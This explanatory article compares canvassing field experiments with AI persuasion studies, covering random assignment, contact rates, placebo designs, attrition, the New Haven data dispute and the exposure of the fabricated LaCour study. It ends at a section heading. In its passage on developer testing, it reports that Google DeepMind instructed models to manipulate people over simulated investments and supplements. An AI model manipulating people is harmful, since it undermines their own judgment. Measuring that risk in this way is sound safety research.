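# What door-to-door canvassing experiments teach about measuring AI persuasion

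## Canvassing experiments and AI persuasion tests in outline

Canvassing means visiting people at home, usually unannounced, to persuade them of something or to get them to vote. Since the late 1990s, political scientists have measured its effects with randomized experiments. Since 2024, researchers have used similar methods in a fast-growing number of studies to measure how much a conversation with an AI chatbot changes a person's political views.

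Canvassing researchers and AI persuasion researchers face the same difficulties. People change their minds for many reasons, they do not always report their views candidly, and those who agree to talk to a canvasser or a chatbot differ from those who refuse. Canvassing researchers spent more than twenty years working out how to deal with these problems. In that time they argued over errors in one well-known data set and discovered that a colleague had fabricated another. AI researchers can adopt the resulting safeguards. How many they have adopted matters in practice because at least one large AI developer now uses persuasion tests to help judge whether a new model is safe to release.

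### Experiments on the doorstep

Modern canvassing experiments began in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. *Does canvassing increase voter turnout* (Gerber and Green, 1999) describes how the researchers randomly chose people from the city's list of registered voters for a visit and left the others alone. Over four weekends, pairs of canvassers, mostly graduate students, delivered a non-partisan message that took at most 30 seconds. Some voters heard that voting was a civic duty, some that the election was close, and some that politicians ignore neighborhoods that don't vote.

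The core of the method is random assignment, in which chance alone decides who goes into the treatment group, which is meant to get the visit, and who goes into the control group, which is not. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in age, habits, interest in politics and even traits nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause. Many earlier studies instead surveyed people about whether a party had contacted them and whether they had voted. Gerber and Green objected that parties tend to seek out people who would vote anyway, so contact and voting would be correlated even if contact had no effect. They also noted that people misremember or misreport both.

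A field experiment is a randomized experiment in which the treatment reaches people in ordinary life, as a knock on the door does. In the New Haven experiment, 44.6% of the control group voted, compared with 46.9% of the treatment group, a difference of about 2.3 percentage points (pp). Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages; relative to the control group's 44.6%, turnout rose by about 5 percent. For every thousand people on the canvassers' lists, about 23 more voted than would have otherwise. These figures were published in 1999, before a dispute over the New Haven data, so they serve better as an illustration than as a final estimate of canvassing's effect.

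Gerber and Green measured turnout afterwards from American public records, which show who voted but not whom they voted for. They found records for all but 4% of the sample. Because they did not have to ask whether people had voted, people could not distort the results by saying what the researchers wanted to hear or by ignoring a questionnaire.

Opinions leave no such record. To learn whether a visit changed what someone thinks about immigration, a researcher has to ask, so the result depends on who answers and how honestly. Some people never return the survey, and others may give the answers they think the researchers want. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested doorstep conversations about transgender people in Miami and put their questions in a survey that appeared unrelated to the visit. For this reason, most of the safeguards that canvassing researchers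 later developed concern attitudes, which are also what most AI persuasion tests measure.

### A deep canvassing conversation, step by step

Deep canvassing replaces the 30-second appeal with a conversation that typically lasts ten minutes or more and is based on a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories. According to the magazine Tricycle, Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method in 2008 to win support for same-sex marriage.

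Kalla and Broockman (2019) describe the method in detail in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, which reports an experiment they ran in Tennessee and California in 2018 on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. The canvasser confirms that they are speaking to the voter on their list, then asks what the voter thinks about a policy and what considerations they see on each side. The canvasser shows interest in the answer without judging it, even if it is hostile to immigrants.

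Next, the canvasser talks about an immigrant they know, or about their own life if they are an immigrant, and asks about the voter's experience with immigrants. The canvasser then asks the voter to describe a time when someone showed them compassion when they really needed it. With further questions, the canvasser invites the voter to work out what these stories imply for the policy, hoping the voter will say it aloud first. The canvasser waits until near the end to correct common misconceptions and explain their own support for the policy. Finally, the canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

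The organizations spent about six weeks testing different wordings on voters outside the study. They dropped a prompt asking about a time the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it did less to convey what immigrants go through. The Miami canvassers followed much the same order, but they asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and they showed a video with arguments from both sides.

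Kalla and Broockman draw the reasoning from psychology. Admitting an error threatens a person's self-image, and yielding to a persuader threatens their sense of independence. An explicit argument also gives people something to rebut. A voter told that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs. Stories are harder to argue with, and conclusions people reach themselves are even harder to resist.

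Kalla and Broockman tested whether exchanging stories mattered by removing the stories from some conversations. One group got the full conversation, which averaged 11 minutes, a second got the talking points without stories, which averaged 5, and a third got about a minute on an unrelated subject. On average, people assigned to the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies on the survey, compared with 29% in the third group. The version without stories had no detectable effect. This is decent evidence that exchanging stories matters, though the full conversation was also twice as long. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did not work better in their second experiment, and that lengthening the shorter version with extra arguments would only have introduced a different confound.

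### The usual AI persuasion test

An AI persuasion test measures how much an AI system changes people's attitudes or behavior through conversation or messages. The system is nearly always a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Designs vary, but one has become standard.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read a statement of political opinion and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. Those in the treatment group had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. The simplest instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can". Conversations could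 run from two to ten turns, with one message from each side per turn, and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the statement again. The persuasive effect was the difference between the average final ratings of the treatment and control groups.

One of the alternative instructions, to use deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. The most effective one, to supply facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. This is weak evidence about how well deep canvassing works in person, because a chatbot has no personal experiences to recount.

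Researchers report these effects in percentage points because the attitude scale runs from 0 to 100, but the unit means something different for turnout. In New Haven, 2.3 pp meant that 23 more people in every thousand voted. An effect of 10 pp on an attitude scale means that the average rating was ten points higher than it otherwise would have been. Everyone might have moved ten points, or a few people much further, and many may still be on the side they started on. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't show that AI is four times as powerful as a canvasser.

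The control group's activity also affects what the result means. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had control participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that both groups talked to a machine but only one encountered an attempt at persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how discussing policy with chatbots shifts people's views, used travel as the neutral topic. A neutral chat was useful there because half of the twelve policy topics concerned people's dealings with AI chatbots, and simply using one might change a person's opinion about those. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models from four companies, control participants instead watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Such a comparison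 still shows whether the whole experience moved people, but it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the chat's novelty.

All of these are survey experiments, meaning randomized experiments in which recruited participants meet the treatment inside a survey. Most also involve forced exposure, in which the researchers pay or require participants to attend to the persuasive material. "Forced" is a little strong, since participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, and most stayed longer. But they had come to take part in a study, and talking to the model was the task. Canvassers don't start with recruited participants, and in New Haven they reached only 36% of the people assigned to a visit. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, describe their paid participants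 as a somewhat captive audience and doubt that anyone could easily get the same engagement at scale outside a paid survey.

That study is also one of the few to measure more than self-reported opinion. After the conversation, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that shifted opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers detected no correlation between the two effects across conditions. If that holds more widely, a test that only measures opinion on a 0–100 scale is a poor guide to what people will do. Signing a petition still takes much less effort than going out to vote.

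### Who runs the tests, and what for

University researchers have run most canvassing experiments, often with the organizations that supply the canvassers, and the results bear on how campaigns spend their money. In *Getting Out the Vote*, a summary of the New Haven research, Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun ask whether campaigns should keep paying for telephone banks or send people door to door. The experiment's results supported door-to-door canvassing.

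Universities run many of the AI tests too, but two new kinds of organization also run them, either with universities or on their own. One is a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its staff worked on all three Hackenburg studies with researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

AI developers also run persuasion tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Researchers followed the usual sequence of measuring a baseline attitude, assigning people at random to an AI conversation or to a comparison group without AI, and measuring the attitude again. They instructed the models to manipulate people, for instance over simulated investments or the choice of dietary supplements.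 King writes that the company bases its tests for harmful manipulation by its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations.

The results of AI persuasion tests can affect how a company releases a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for several dangers, including harmful manipulation. Beyond this threshold, a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google assesses a new frontier model against these thresholds before its first release to outsiders, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It considers the risk acceptable if the model is below every threshold, but a model above the manipulation threshold needs protective measures before release. Test results are only part of the evidence, along with expert judgment, but a test that overstates persuasion could lead to needless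 restrictions, and one that understates it could contribute to the release of a dangerous model without the protections it needs.

### Timeline

- 1998–2000: Gerber and Green run the New Haven experiment. They publish the canvassing results in 1999 and add telephone calls and mail in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000).
- 2005: Kosuke Imai disputes their analysis, and Gerber and Green publish a correction and a reply.
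- 2014: Michael LaCour and Donald Green report in *Science* that a brief doorstep conversation can produce large changes in attitudes toward same-sex marriage.
- 2015: Green retracts the article. LaCour had faked the study, as The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) recounts.
- 2016: Broockman and Kalla publish the Miami experiment, also in *Science*.
- 2024: Costello, Pennycook and Rand report that conversations with an AI durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories.
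- 2025: *Science* publishes the study with 76,977 participants, and *Nature* publishes experiments by Lin and colleagues on persuading voters.
- 2026: Google DeepMind releases its manipulation studies in March. The petition experiments follow in April, and in June the first version of the study that pits AI against debaters and professional canvassers.

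## Random assignment, missed contacts and dropout

Random assignment makes two groups alike only when they are assigned. After that, callers can work from the wrong list, most people may never come to the door, and some of those who do may ignore the follow-up survey. Canvassing researchers ran into all three problems, the first of them in the New Haven experiment.

### Assigned and reached

In 2000, Gerber and Green published results for the experiment's other two treatments, postcards and telephone calls from a commercial phone bank. Visits still looked effective, but Gerber and Green estimated that a call lowered turnout by about five percentage points among the people who took it. They called this one of their most surprising results and concluded only that such calls do not raise turnout.

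Nobody can observe that five-point figure directly. Only about a quarter of the people assigned a call answered it. *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?* (Imai, 2005) found that those who answered were on average nine years older than the control group and 19 points more likely to have voted in 1996. Many of them would have voted anyway, so comparing them with the control group would overstate the calls' effect.

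Researchers therefore start from the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to treatment and everyone assigned to control, reached or not. This keeps the two groups exactly as chance made them, but it mixes people who had a conversation with people who were out. To learn what the conversation itself did, a researcher needs the complier average causal effect, the average effect among people who receive the treatment if and only if assigned to it. These people are known as compliers. The calculation uses the contact rate, the share of people assigned to treatment who actually receive it:

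complier average causal effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ contact rate

Nickerson (2005) explains the reasoning in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*. Suppose canvassers reach 40% of the treatment group. Because the groups were assigned at random, about 40% of the control group would also have talked to a canvasser if one had knocked. The remaining 60% of each group had no conversation, so their outcomes should be the same on average, and any difference between the groups must come from the 40%. A 2-point difference between the full groups then means an effect of 5 points among the people reached (2 ÷ 0.4).

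For New Haven voters assigned only a visit, Imai reported an intent-to-treat effect of 3.6 points and a contact rate of 28%. Dividing the effect by the contact rate gives a complier effect of about 13 points. This calculation is valid only if assignment was truly random, nobody in the control group got the treatment, and assignment affects people only through the conversation. It also magnifies errors. Imai pointed out that at a contact rate of 25%, a five-point error in the intent-to-treat effect can become a 20-point error in the complier effect.

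### The dispute over the New Haven data

Imai, then a graduate student, had sent Gerber and Green a draft pointing to signs that they had not carried out the experiment as described. They checked their records and found that the phone bank had mixed up one of their two voter lists with a list for a separate experiment in West Haven. As a result, some voters heard a request to donate blood instead of a request to vote. Gerber and Green posted corrected data with an explanation of the error, retracted some of the published numbers and replaced the article's key table.

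Imai argued that the correction was not enough because the assignment itself did not look random. In single-voter households, 42% of the people assigned a call had voted in the previous election, compared with 47% of the control group. Past voters were about 40 points more likely to vote than people who had not voted, so that gap alone would lower the treatment group's turnout by about two points. With a contact rate of one quarter, this would lower the estimated effect of reaching someone by about eight points.

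He also tested balance, meaning how similar the groups were before treatment, by checking whether voters' age, party, ward, household size and voting history could predict who was assigned a call. Under true randomization they should not. In the corrected data, chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than 1% of the time for the phone calls, and far less often for the visits and postcards.

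Imai also objected to the comparison groups. Many voters were assigned more than one treatment, and Gerber and Green's control group for calls included people assigned a visit or a postcard. Imai instead compared people assigned only a call with people assigned nothing. With these groups and the corrected data, the estimated effect of taking a call was −3.1 points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could easily have been zero.

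Imai no longer trusted the random assignment, so he used matching. He compared the turnout of each person who took a call with that of people in the control group who had nearly the same recorded characteristics. He estimated that calls raised turnout by about five points, reversing the original result.

Gerber and Green (2005), in *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings*, replied that their conclusions held in the corrected data and that Imai's analysis contained statistical, computational and reporting errors. Hansen and Bowers (2008), in *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies*, summarize three arguments in the reply. First, Imai's test treated voters as if they had been randomly assigned individually, but the experiment had assigned whole households. Second, a much larger replication of the telephone experiment, which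 did assign individuals, produced results consistent with the original. Third, simulations suggested that the test could indicate a failure of randomization even when assignment was random.

Accounting for households changed the results, even though no household in the study had more than two voters. Hansen and Bowers had a computer redraw the assignment of households a million times and recorded how large the imbalances were by chance alone. One measure of age looked close to suspicious when they ignored households, with a probability of 0.06, but unremarkable when they took households into account, with a probability of 0.31. Imai could not have made this correction because, as he had noted, the data available to him did not show who lived with whom.

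Hansen and Bowers also found that Imai's kind of test becomes unreliable when it includes many characteristics relative to the number of people. In a sample of 100 households, a version meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time did so 37% of the time. Their own test found the assignment of phone calls well balanced. About 92% of random assignments would have produced larger imbalances in the main characteristics, and about 53% would have when the test also included combinations of those characteristics. They examined only the phone calls, so they did not directly address Imai's more extreme results for visits and postcards, though those came from the same kind of test.

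In *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment*, Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2005) tested whether matching had found a real benefit. Before the 2002 elections in Iowa and Michigan, they randomly assigned 60,000 households to a get-out-the-vote call and left more than 1.8 million as controls. Comparing the groups as assigned, they found that the calls did not increase turnout. They then ignored the random assignment and matched people who had taken a call with similar people in the control group. Although they found exact matches for more than 90% of the people who had taken a call, the method showed a large benefit that did not exist.

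People who answer the phone and listen to a script evidently differ from people who do not, in ways that age and voting history don't capture. A comparison of the study's two phone banks strongly supports this explanation. One phone bank made fewer attempts to reach each person, so it reached only the people who were easiest to find. Matching made that phone bank look more effective than the other, while the experimental comparison showed no significant difference. Two of the three researchers were parties to the original dispute, but they said that matching can work elsewhere, and the size of the experiment makes the result hard to dismiss.

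Imai was right that something had gone wrong in the New Haven experiment, and his persistence led to the correction. On the effect of the calls, the evidence favors Gerber and Green. Later studies also support them, although Ha and Karlan note that substantial gains in turnout came mainly from calls by volunteers, while experiments with commercial phone banks found no effect.

### The price of an unanswered door

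Even when assignment works perfectly, an experiment with a low contact rate needs many more survey responses. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives the example of a study meant to detect a 5-point change in attitudes. If canvassers reach only 20% of the people assigned to them, a 5-point effect on the people they reach averages out to 1 point across the whole treatment group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the researchers need about 80,000 survey responses.

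Suppose for now that everyone answers the survey. At $3 for each attempted visit and $5 for each response, 40,000 visits cost $120,000 and 80,000 responses cost $400,000, for a total of $520,000. If canvassers could reach everybody, 3,200 responses would be enough and the study would cost $20,800. Reaching only a fifth of people makes the required sample 25 times as large, because the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size.

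Most people do not answer surveys. With a telephone response rate of 10%, canvassers would have to attempt visits to 400,000 people for 40,000 of them to answer the survey. The visits alone would cost $1.2 million.

### Placebo conversations

Most of that money goes on people who were never home. Researchers could exclude these people from the analysis if they knew which members of the control group would also not have been home, but in the usual design nobody knocks on the control group's doors. A placebo design solves this by having canvassers visit the control group too and talk about something unrelated. In an experiment by Broockman and colleagues on abortion canvassing, the placebo conversation was about recycling.

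Researchers then compare the people in each group who opened the door and gave their name. The canvasser has to establish who is at the door before either script begins, because otherwise people who shut the door on hearing the word "abortion" would drop out of one group but not the other.

Broockman and colleagues measure the benefit by variance, which is how much an estimate would vary from one run of the experiment to the next. For *N* people split evenly between the groups and a contact rate of *A*, the variance of the complier effect is proportional to 1/(*N* × *A*²) in the usual design, and to 1/(*N* × *A*) with a placebo. At a contact rate of one quarter, the placebo design therefore needs a quarter as many people for the same precision.

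The saving on visits is smaller than that, because canvassers now have to visit both groups. At this contact rate the cost of visits halves, and a placebo saves nothing on visits once canvassers reach more than half the people on their list. Survey costs fall much further, to one sixteenth, because researchers need to survey only the people canvassers reached.

The method works only if the two scripts reach the same kinds of people, the placebo does not affect the attitude under study, and the same kinds of people drop out of both groups afterwards. The first condition would fail if a canvasser tried harder at doors assigned the campaign's script than at doors assigned the placebo.

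### Why four practices work better than one

The placebo is one of four practices that Broockman and colleagues recommend. Another is to recruit people to an online survey from a defined list, such as the voter register, instead of taking whoever responds to an advertisement. A third is to survey them at least once before treatment to get a baseline. The fourth is to ask several questions about the same attitude and average the answers into an index.

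Researchers write to registered voters and invite them to take an online survey on many topics. Canvassers visit only the people who completed it, and deliver either the persuasive script or the placebo. The researchers then email a follow-up survey to the people the canvassers reached. The visit and the surveys appear unrelated, as they did in the Miami experiment, which used all four practices.

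None of the four was new, but researchers had rarely combined them, and some do little or nothing alone. The table shows what a study with two follow-up surveys would cost at a fixed level of precision. The costs are calculated from Broockman and colleagues' formulas and example values, which include a 25% contact rate and a 7% response rate to a first survey.

| Design | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
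| None of the four practices | $1,006,000 |
| Index only, by telephone | $1,326,000 |
| Online survey only | $1,006,000 |
| Baseline survey only, by telephone | $768,000 |
| Placebo only | $363,000 |
| Online survey, baseline and index, without a placebo | $113,000 |
| All four practices | $20,000 |

Without a baseline survey, an index raises the cost of a study, because longer telephone interviews are more expensive and there are no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. With a baseline, an index is very valuable. Much of the variation in people's final answers reflects what they thought at the start, and researchers can use the baseline to subtract that part. The more stable the answers are, the more they can subtract. In the abortion study, answers to a single question had an average correlation of 0.5 between surveys, while the index had a correlation of 0.9. The baseline therefore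 accounts for 25% of the variation with one question and 81% with the index. Compared with a study that has no baseline, the study needs 75% as many people if it uses one question and 19% as many if it uses the index.

The online survey makes the index affordable, since a $5 reward was enough to get people to answer more than 50 questions. It also makes people easier to survey again. About 75% of those who completed an online baseline answered the next survey, compared with 35% by telephone. The baseline also keeps canvassers from wasting persuasive or placebo conversations on people who will never answer a survey.

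These figures apply to doorstep canvassing in the United States, and other settings can call for a different design. For a hypothetical public health campaign in Liberia, where interviewers found 97% of people at home, Broockman and colleagues calculate that the cheapest design would use a telephone survey with a baseline and a placebo but only one question. If a partner organization refused to deliver a placebo, the baseline would no longer be worth its cost.

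Whatever combination is used, the result describes only people who answer surveys and open their doors. When Broockman and colleagues recruited a national sample of American voters online, respondents were somewhat more educated and politically active than voters in general, though overall they resembled the voter list more closely than telephone respondents did.

### Dropout that the treatment causes

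When people skip the final survey, the sample shrinks, but the groups remain comparable if the same kinds of people drop out of both. The danger is differential attrition, which is dropout that the treatment influences. Broockman and colleagues give the example of phone calls supporting Hillary Clinton that annoy Donald Trump's supporters and make them less willing to answer a later survey.

An invented example shows how this creates a false effect. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 voters, half of whom support a candidate, and a canvassing visit changes nobody's mind. In the control group, 70% of both supporters and opponents answer the survey, so measured support is 50%. In the treatment group, the visit pleases supporters and irritates opponents, so 75% of supporters answer but only 65% of opponents do. Measured support is then 53.6% (375 of 700 respondents), and the visit appears to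 have raised support by 3.6 percentage points.

Exactly 700 people answered in each group, so comparing response rates alone would not reveal a problem. But in the baseline survey before the visit, 50% of these respondents in the control group were supporters, compared with 53.6% in the treatment group. Random assignment had made the groups equal, so something after assignment must have separated them. The researcher can also use the baseline to adjust for this difference by comparing people who began with the same view.

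Public records are a poor substitute for a baseline survey. Broockman and colleagues draw on a canvassing study by Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), which measured opinions by telephone and had no baseline survey. Differential attrition biased that study's results enough to matter, yet commercial and administrative data about the voters explained only 0.5% of the variation in whom they said they would vote for. Two groups could look identical on such data and still differ considerably in their politics. Studies at the time usually had no baseline survey, so differential attrition may well have distorted earlier results unnoticed.

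### Comparable groups in AI persuasion tests

AI persuasion tests avoid most of the contact problem. Participants are already at their screens when software assigns them to a group, and the chat opens on the next page. If nearly everyone starts the conversation, the intent-to-treat effect and the complier average causal effect are almost the same, and researchers do not need 80,000 people to detect a 5-point change. The problem returns outside paid surveys, because someone first has to get people to talk to the chatbot.

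Assignment by software also prevents the kind of mix-up that happened in New Haven, but it does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticize a 2024 test by the AI developer Anthropic, in which people read a single argument written by a person or by an AI. People who took part more than once were much more common among readers of the human arguments. If chance had assigned each person to a type of argument, they should have been about equally common in both groups. Like the shortfall of past voters in New Haven, this imbalance is a warning sign, not proof that the result is wrong. Chen and colleagues also call the experimental design unclear and object that the analysis compared human and AI arguments across different claims instead of within each claim, so differences between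 the claims could be mistaken for differences between the writers.

Their own experiments used much of the canvassing design. Two members of the team, Joshua Kalla and Jasjeet Sekhon, had also worked on the 2017 study of how the four practices reinforce one another. In the first experiment, 5,198 people recruited through Prolific watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, or chatted with an AI that argued for the same policy. The researchers averaged three questions into an index, used information collected before treatment to make the estimates more precise, and tested for imbalance and differential attrition. Of the four practices, they left out only recruitment from a defined list. Their second experiment, with 5,267 people, covered three issues and assigned people at random within each issue,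 which avoids the flaw they saw in Anthropic's analysis, but it used only one question per issue.

When the placebo is a video, the treatment and placebo groups can lose different kinds of people even if the AI's arguments offend nobody. Someone who dislikes typing may abandon a chat that requires several minutes of it, yet sit through a video. Canvassing experiments rarely have this problem because people stand and talk in both the persuasive visit and the placebo visit. A neutral chat, like those in *DeliberationBench* and the 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, avoids it.

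The timing of assignment matters for the same reason. In the 2025 British study with 76,977 participants, software assigned people after they had first rated the political statement, so everyone in the comparison had a baseline rating, much as in a canvassing study. But anyone who quit after assignment might have done so because of what the chatbot wrote. To preserve the random assignment, researchers have to include these people in the analysis, which means getting a final rating from them.

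Excluding participants who quit the chat early because they did not receive the full treatment repeats the mistake of comparing only the people who answered the phone. Comparing baseline views may not reveal the resulting bias. Suppose two participants both rate a policy at 40 out of 100 before the chat. One finds the chatbot's arguments interesting, stays to the end and moves to 50. The other finds them irritating and closes the window, with no change in view. If only the first is counted, the starting views still look balanced, but the measured effect is 10 points when the true average is 5.

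The British study reduced this risk by paying participants even if they stopped after two turns, so anyone bored or annoyed could end the chat early and stay in the study. Paying only for completed conversations encourages people to continue, but the study then loses the final ratings of those who leave anyway. In either design, readers can judge the risk only if they know how many people in each group were assigned, began the chat and gave a final answer.

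Dropout becomes a problem again in follow-up surveys. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants, or 66%, answered again after five weeks. The chatbot's effect on the five-point scale fell from 0.363 points immediately after the conversation to 0.206 at the follow-up, and the effect of the teacher's video fell from 0.349 to 0.196, so both shrank by a little over 40%. That similarity is mildly reassuring, because dropout could explain the lasting effects only if a typed conversation and a three-minute video had led much the same people to drop out.

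## How the fabricated canvassing study was detected

Chen and colleagues got 66% of their participants to answer again after five weeks. A canvassing study published in *Science* in December 2014 reported that nearly 90% of its panel answered follow-up surveys that ran for nine months. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote it with Donald Green of the New Haven experiment, who was by then a professor at Columbia University.

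LaCour and Green described an excellent design. They said they recruited people from the voter register, surveyed them online, then sent canvassers with either a persuasive script or a placebo script about recycling, and measured opinions in surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon later recommended much the same combination of practices, but none of them protects against a researcher fabricating the survey responses.

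### The claim and its reception

The canvassers and their visits were real. In June 2013 the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent 41 canvassers, 22 gay and 19 straight, to voters in precincts that had backed California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage. Conversations averaged 22 minutes. Midway through, gay canvassers revealed that they wanted to marry but the law did not let them, while straight canvassers talked about a child, friend or relative in that position.

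LaCour and Green measured support for same-sex marriage on a scale from 1 to 5. They reported that, within days of the conversation, support had risen by 0.41 points among voters who met a gay canvasser and by 0.56 points among those who met a straight one. They compared the average shift to the difference in support between Ohio and Massachusetts. Nine months later, they reported, the effect of straight canvassers had fallen to 0.07 points, while that of gay canvassers had grown to 0.77. Support had also risen by 0.41 points among people who lived with a voter who had met a gay canvasser. A second, smaller study seemed to confirm the pattern.

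Persuasion usually fades, as it did in the chatbot experiment by Chen and colleagues, so an effect that nearly doubles in nine months and spreads through the household is much stranger than a large initial effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman's first reaction to the numbers was "They're huge", as Healy (2015) reports in *Fake Science, Real Consequences*. Gelman wondered how a personal story could have such a large effect when opinions are so hard to change.

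Gelman nevertheless found an explanation, according to Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes*. He reasoned that opinion on gay rights was moving quickly and that many Californians were going to change their minds anyway. Gelman (2015) wrote in *In my previous post on the topic I expressed surprise* that he was free to suggest fabrication but never thought of it, which he called "a true failure of imagination on my part".

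The New York Times and other newspapers covered the study, and the radio program *This American Life* built a segment around it. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that the study won an award and helped LaCour get a job offer from Princeton. A political scientist at Northwestern University told Bartlett that he could think of no paper in the field that had received more media coverage.

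### A pilot study that fell short

David Broockman, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, saw early results from LaCour's study in 2013 and wanted to run his own version. LaCour appeared to be paying about 10,000 respondents about $100 each, a total of about a million dollars, which was far more than a graduate student could normally spend. Broockman asked survey companies for quotes, and most replied that they could not do such a study. He also called uSamp, the firm LaCour said he had used, without mentioning LaCour's name. The salesperson was unsure whether the firm could do it, and Broockman dropped the matter.

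When the article came out, LaCour posted the data. This was still relatively uncommon in 2014, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). Broockman and a fellow student, Joshua Kalla, used the data to plan an extension of the study. They needed to know its response rates and how stable respondents' answers were to decide how large their own experiment had to be.

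Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) report in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that the answers were more stable than in any other repeated survey Broockman and Kalla had seen, and that the response rates were higher than they expected. The two set their doubts aside and waited to see whether they could match those figures. Broockman had raised his concerns with friends and advisers, who mostly told him to keep quiet because a young researcher had little to gain from challenging someone else's work. When he posted some of the evidence on an anonymous forum for political scientists, the moderator deleted it.

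The pilot began on May 6, 2015. Broockman and Kalla wrote to 13,878 voters in Miami, offering as much per survey as LaCour said he had paid. About a week later, roughly 100 people (less than 1%) had agreed to take part, compared with the more than 12% that LaCour and Green had reported.

On May 15 Broockman and Kalla contacted the survey firm, hoping to learn how it had achieved such a good response. They asked for the employee who they believed had worked on the study. The firm replied that it did not know the project, had never employed anyone by that name, and could not perform many of the recruitment procedures LaCour and Green had described.

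Broockman and Kalla went back to the data that day, found four irregularities and described them to Green. He suggested further checks, one of which revealed a fifth. The next day they brought in Peter Aronow, a Yale political scientist with expertise in statistics, and found the survey that the data had apparently come from. By May 17 the three had sent Green a report listing eight irregularities, with the code to reproduce each one.

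They first checked that they had the right file, since LaCour might have posted simulated data from a class by mistake. They used the file to recalculate a result from the second study, a 6.8-point increase in warmth toward gay people among those reached, and got exactly the published number.

### Baseline answers from another survey

The 6.8 points are measured on a "feeling thermometer", a question on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. The file contained baseline ratings of gay men and lesbians from 11,948 people, 9,507 in the first study and 2,441 in the second. The ratings looked like real survey answers, and Broockman suspected they came from someone else's survey.

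He thought of the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a national online survey. LaCour and Green had taken their question wording from it and reported one of its results, so they clearly had access to it. The data were not generally available to the public, but Kalla found a copy in the files that another political scientist, Michael Tesler, had posted with an unrelated article.

Broockman and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every score from 0 to 100, the test calculates the share of people in each set who gave that score or lower. The result, D, is the largest gap between the two shares at any score. It is 0 if the sets have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap.

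D was 0.0087 between LaCour's data and the CCAP, so the shares never differed by as much as one percentage point. The p-value was 0.48, meaning that two random samples from the same population would differ by at least this much 48% of the time. LaCour's two studies were also indistinguishable from each other (D = 0.0139, p = 0.85), although they supposedly covered different parts of Los Angeles County and relied on volunteers who recruited their friends and relatives.

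A weak test can give a high p-value even when two sets of data have different origins, but this test was sensitive enough to detect real differences. When Broockman and colleagues kept only the Californians in the CCAP, D rose to 0.06, a gap that chance would produce about twice in ten billion tries. LaCour's supposed Los Angeles voters therefore resembled the whole country more closely than they resembled other Californians. Three waves of another national survey differed much more from LaCour's data, with D around 0.25 to 0.28, as did the researchers' own surveys in Philadelphia and Miami.

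Many people in the CCAP had skipped the question, but LaCour's file had no blanks. To get the match, Broockman and colleagues had to count each blank as a 50. This is the usual convention, and web surveys typically start the slider there. Such a routine choice seems unlikely to make two unrelated surveys agree so closely.

The second irregularity was in how the thermometer ratings related to answers on the five-point question about same-sex marriage. In each study, about a third of respondents gave the lowest answer on marriage, and a similar share gave the highest. Among respondents who gave the same marriage answer, the thermometer ratings followed nearly the same pattern in both studies. This is weaker evidence than the CCAP match, partly because Tesler's copy of the CCAP did not include the marriage question. Broockman and colleagues could therefore show that LaCour's two samples looked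 alike, but not that the marriage answers came from the CCAP.

### Follow-up answers that were too regular

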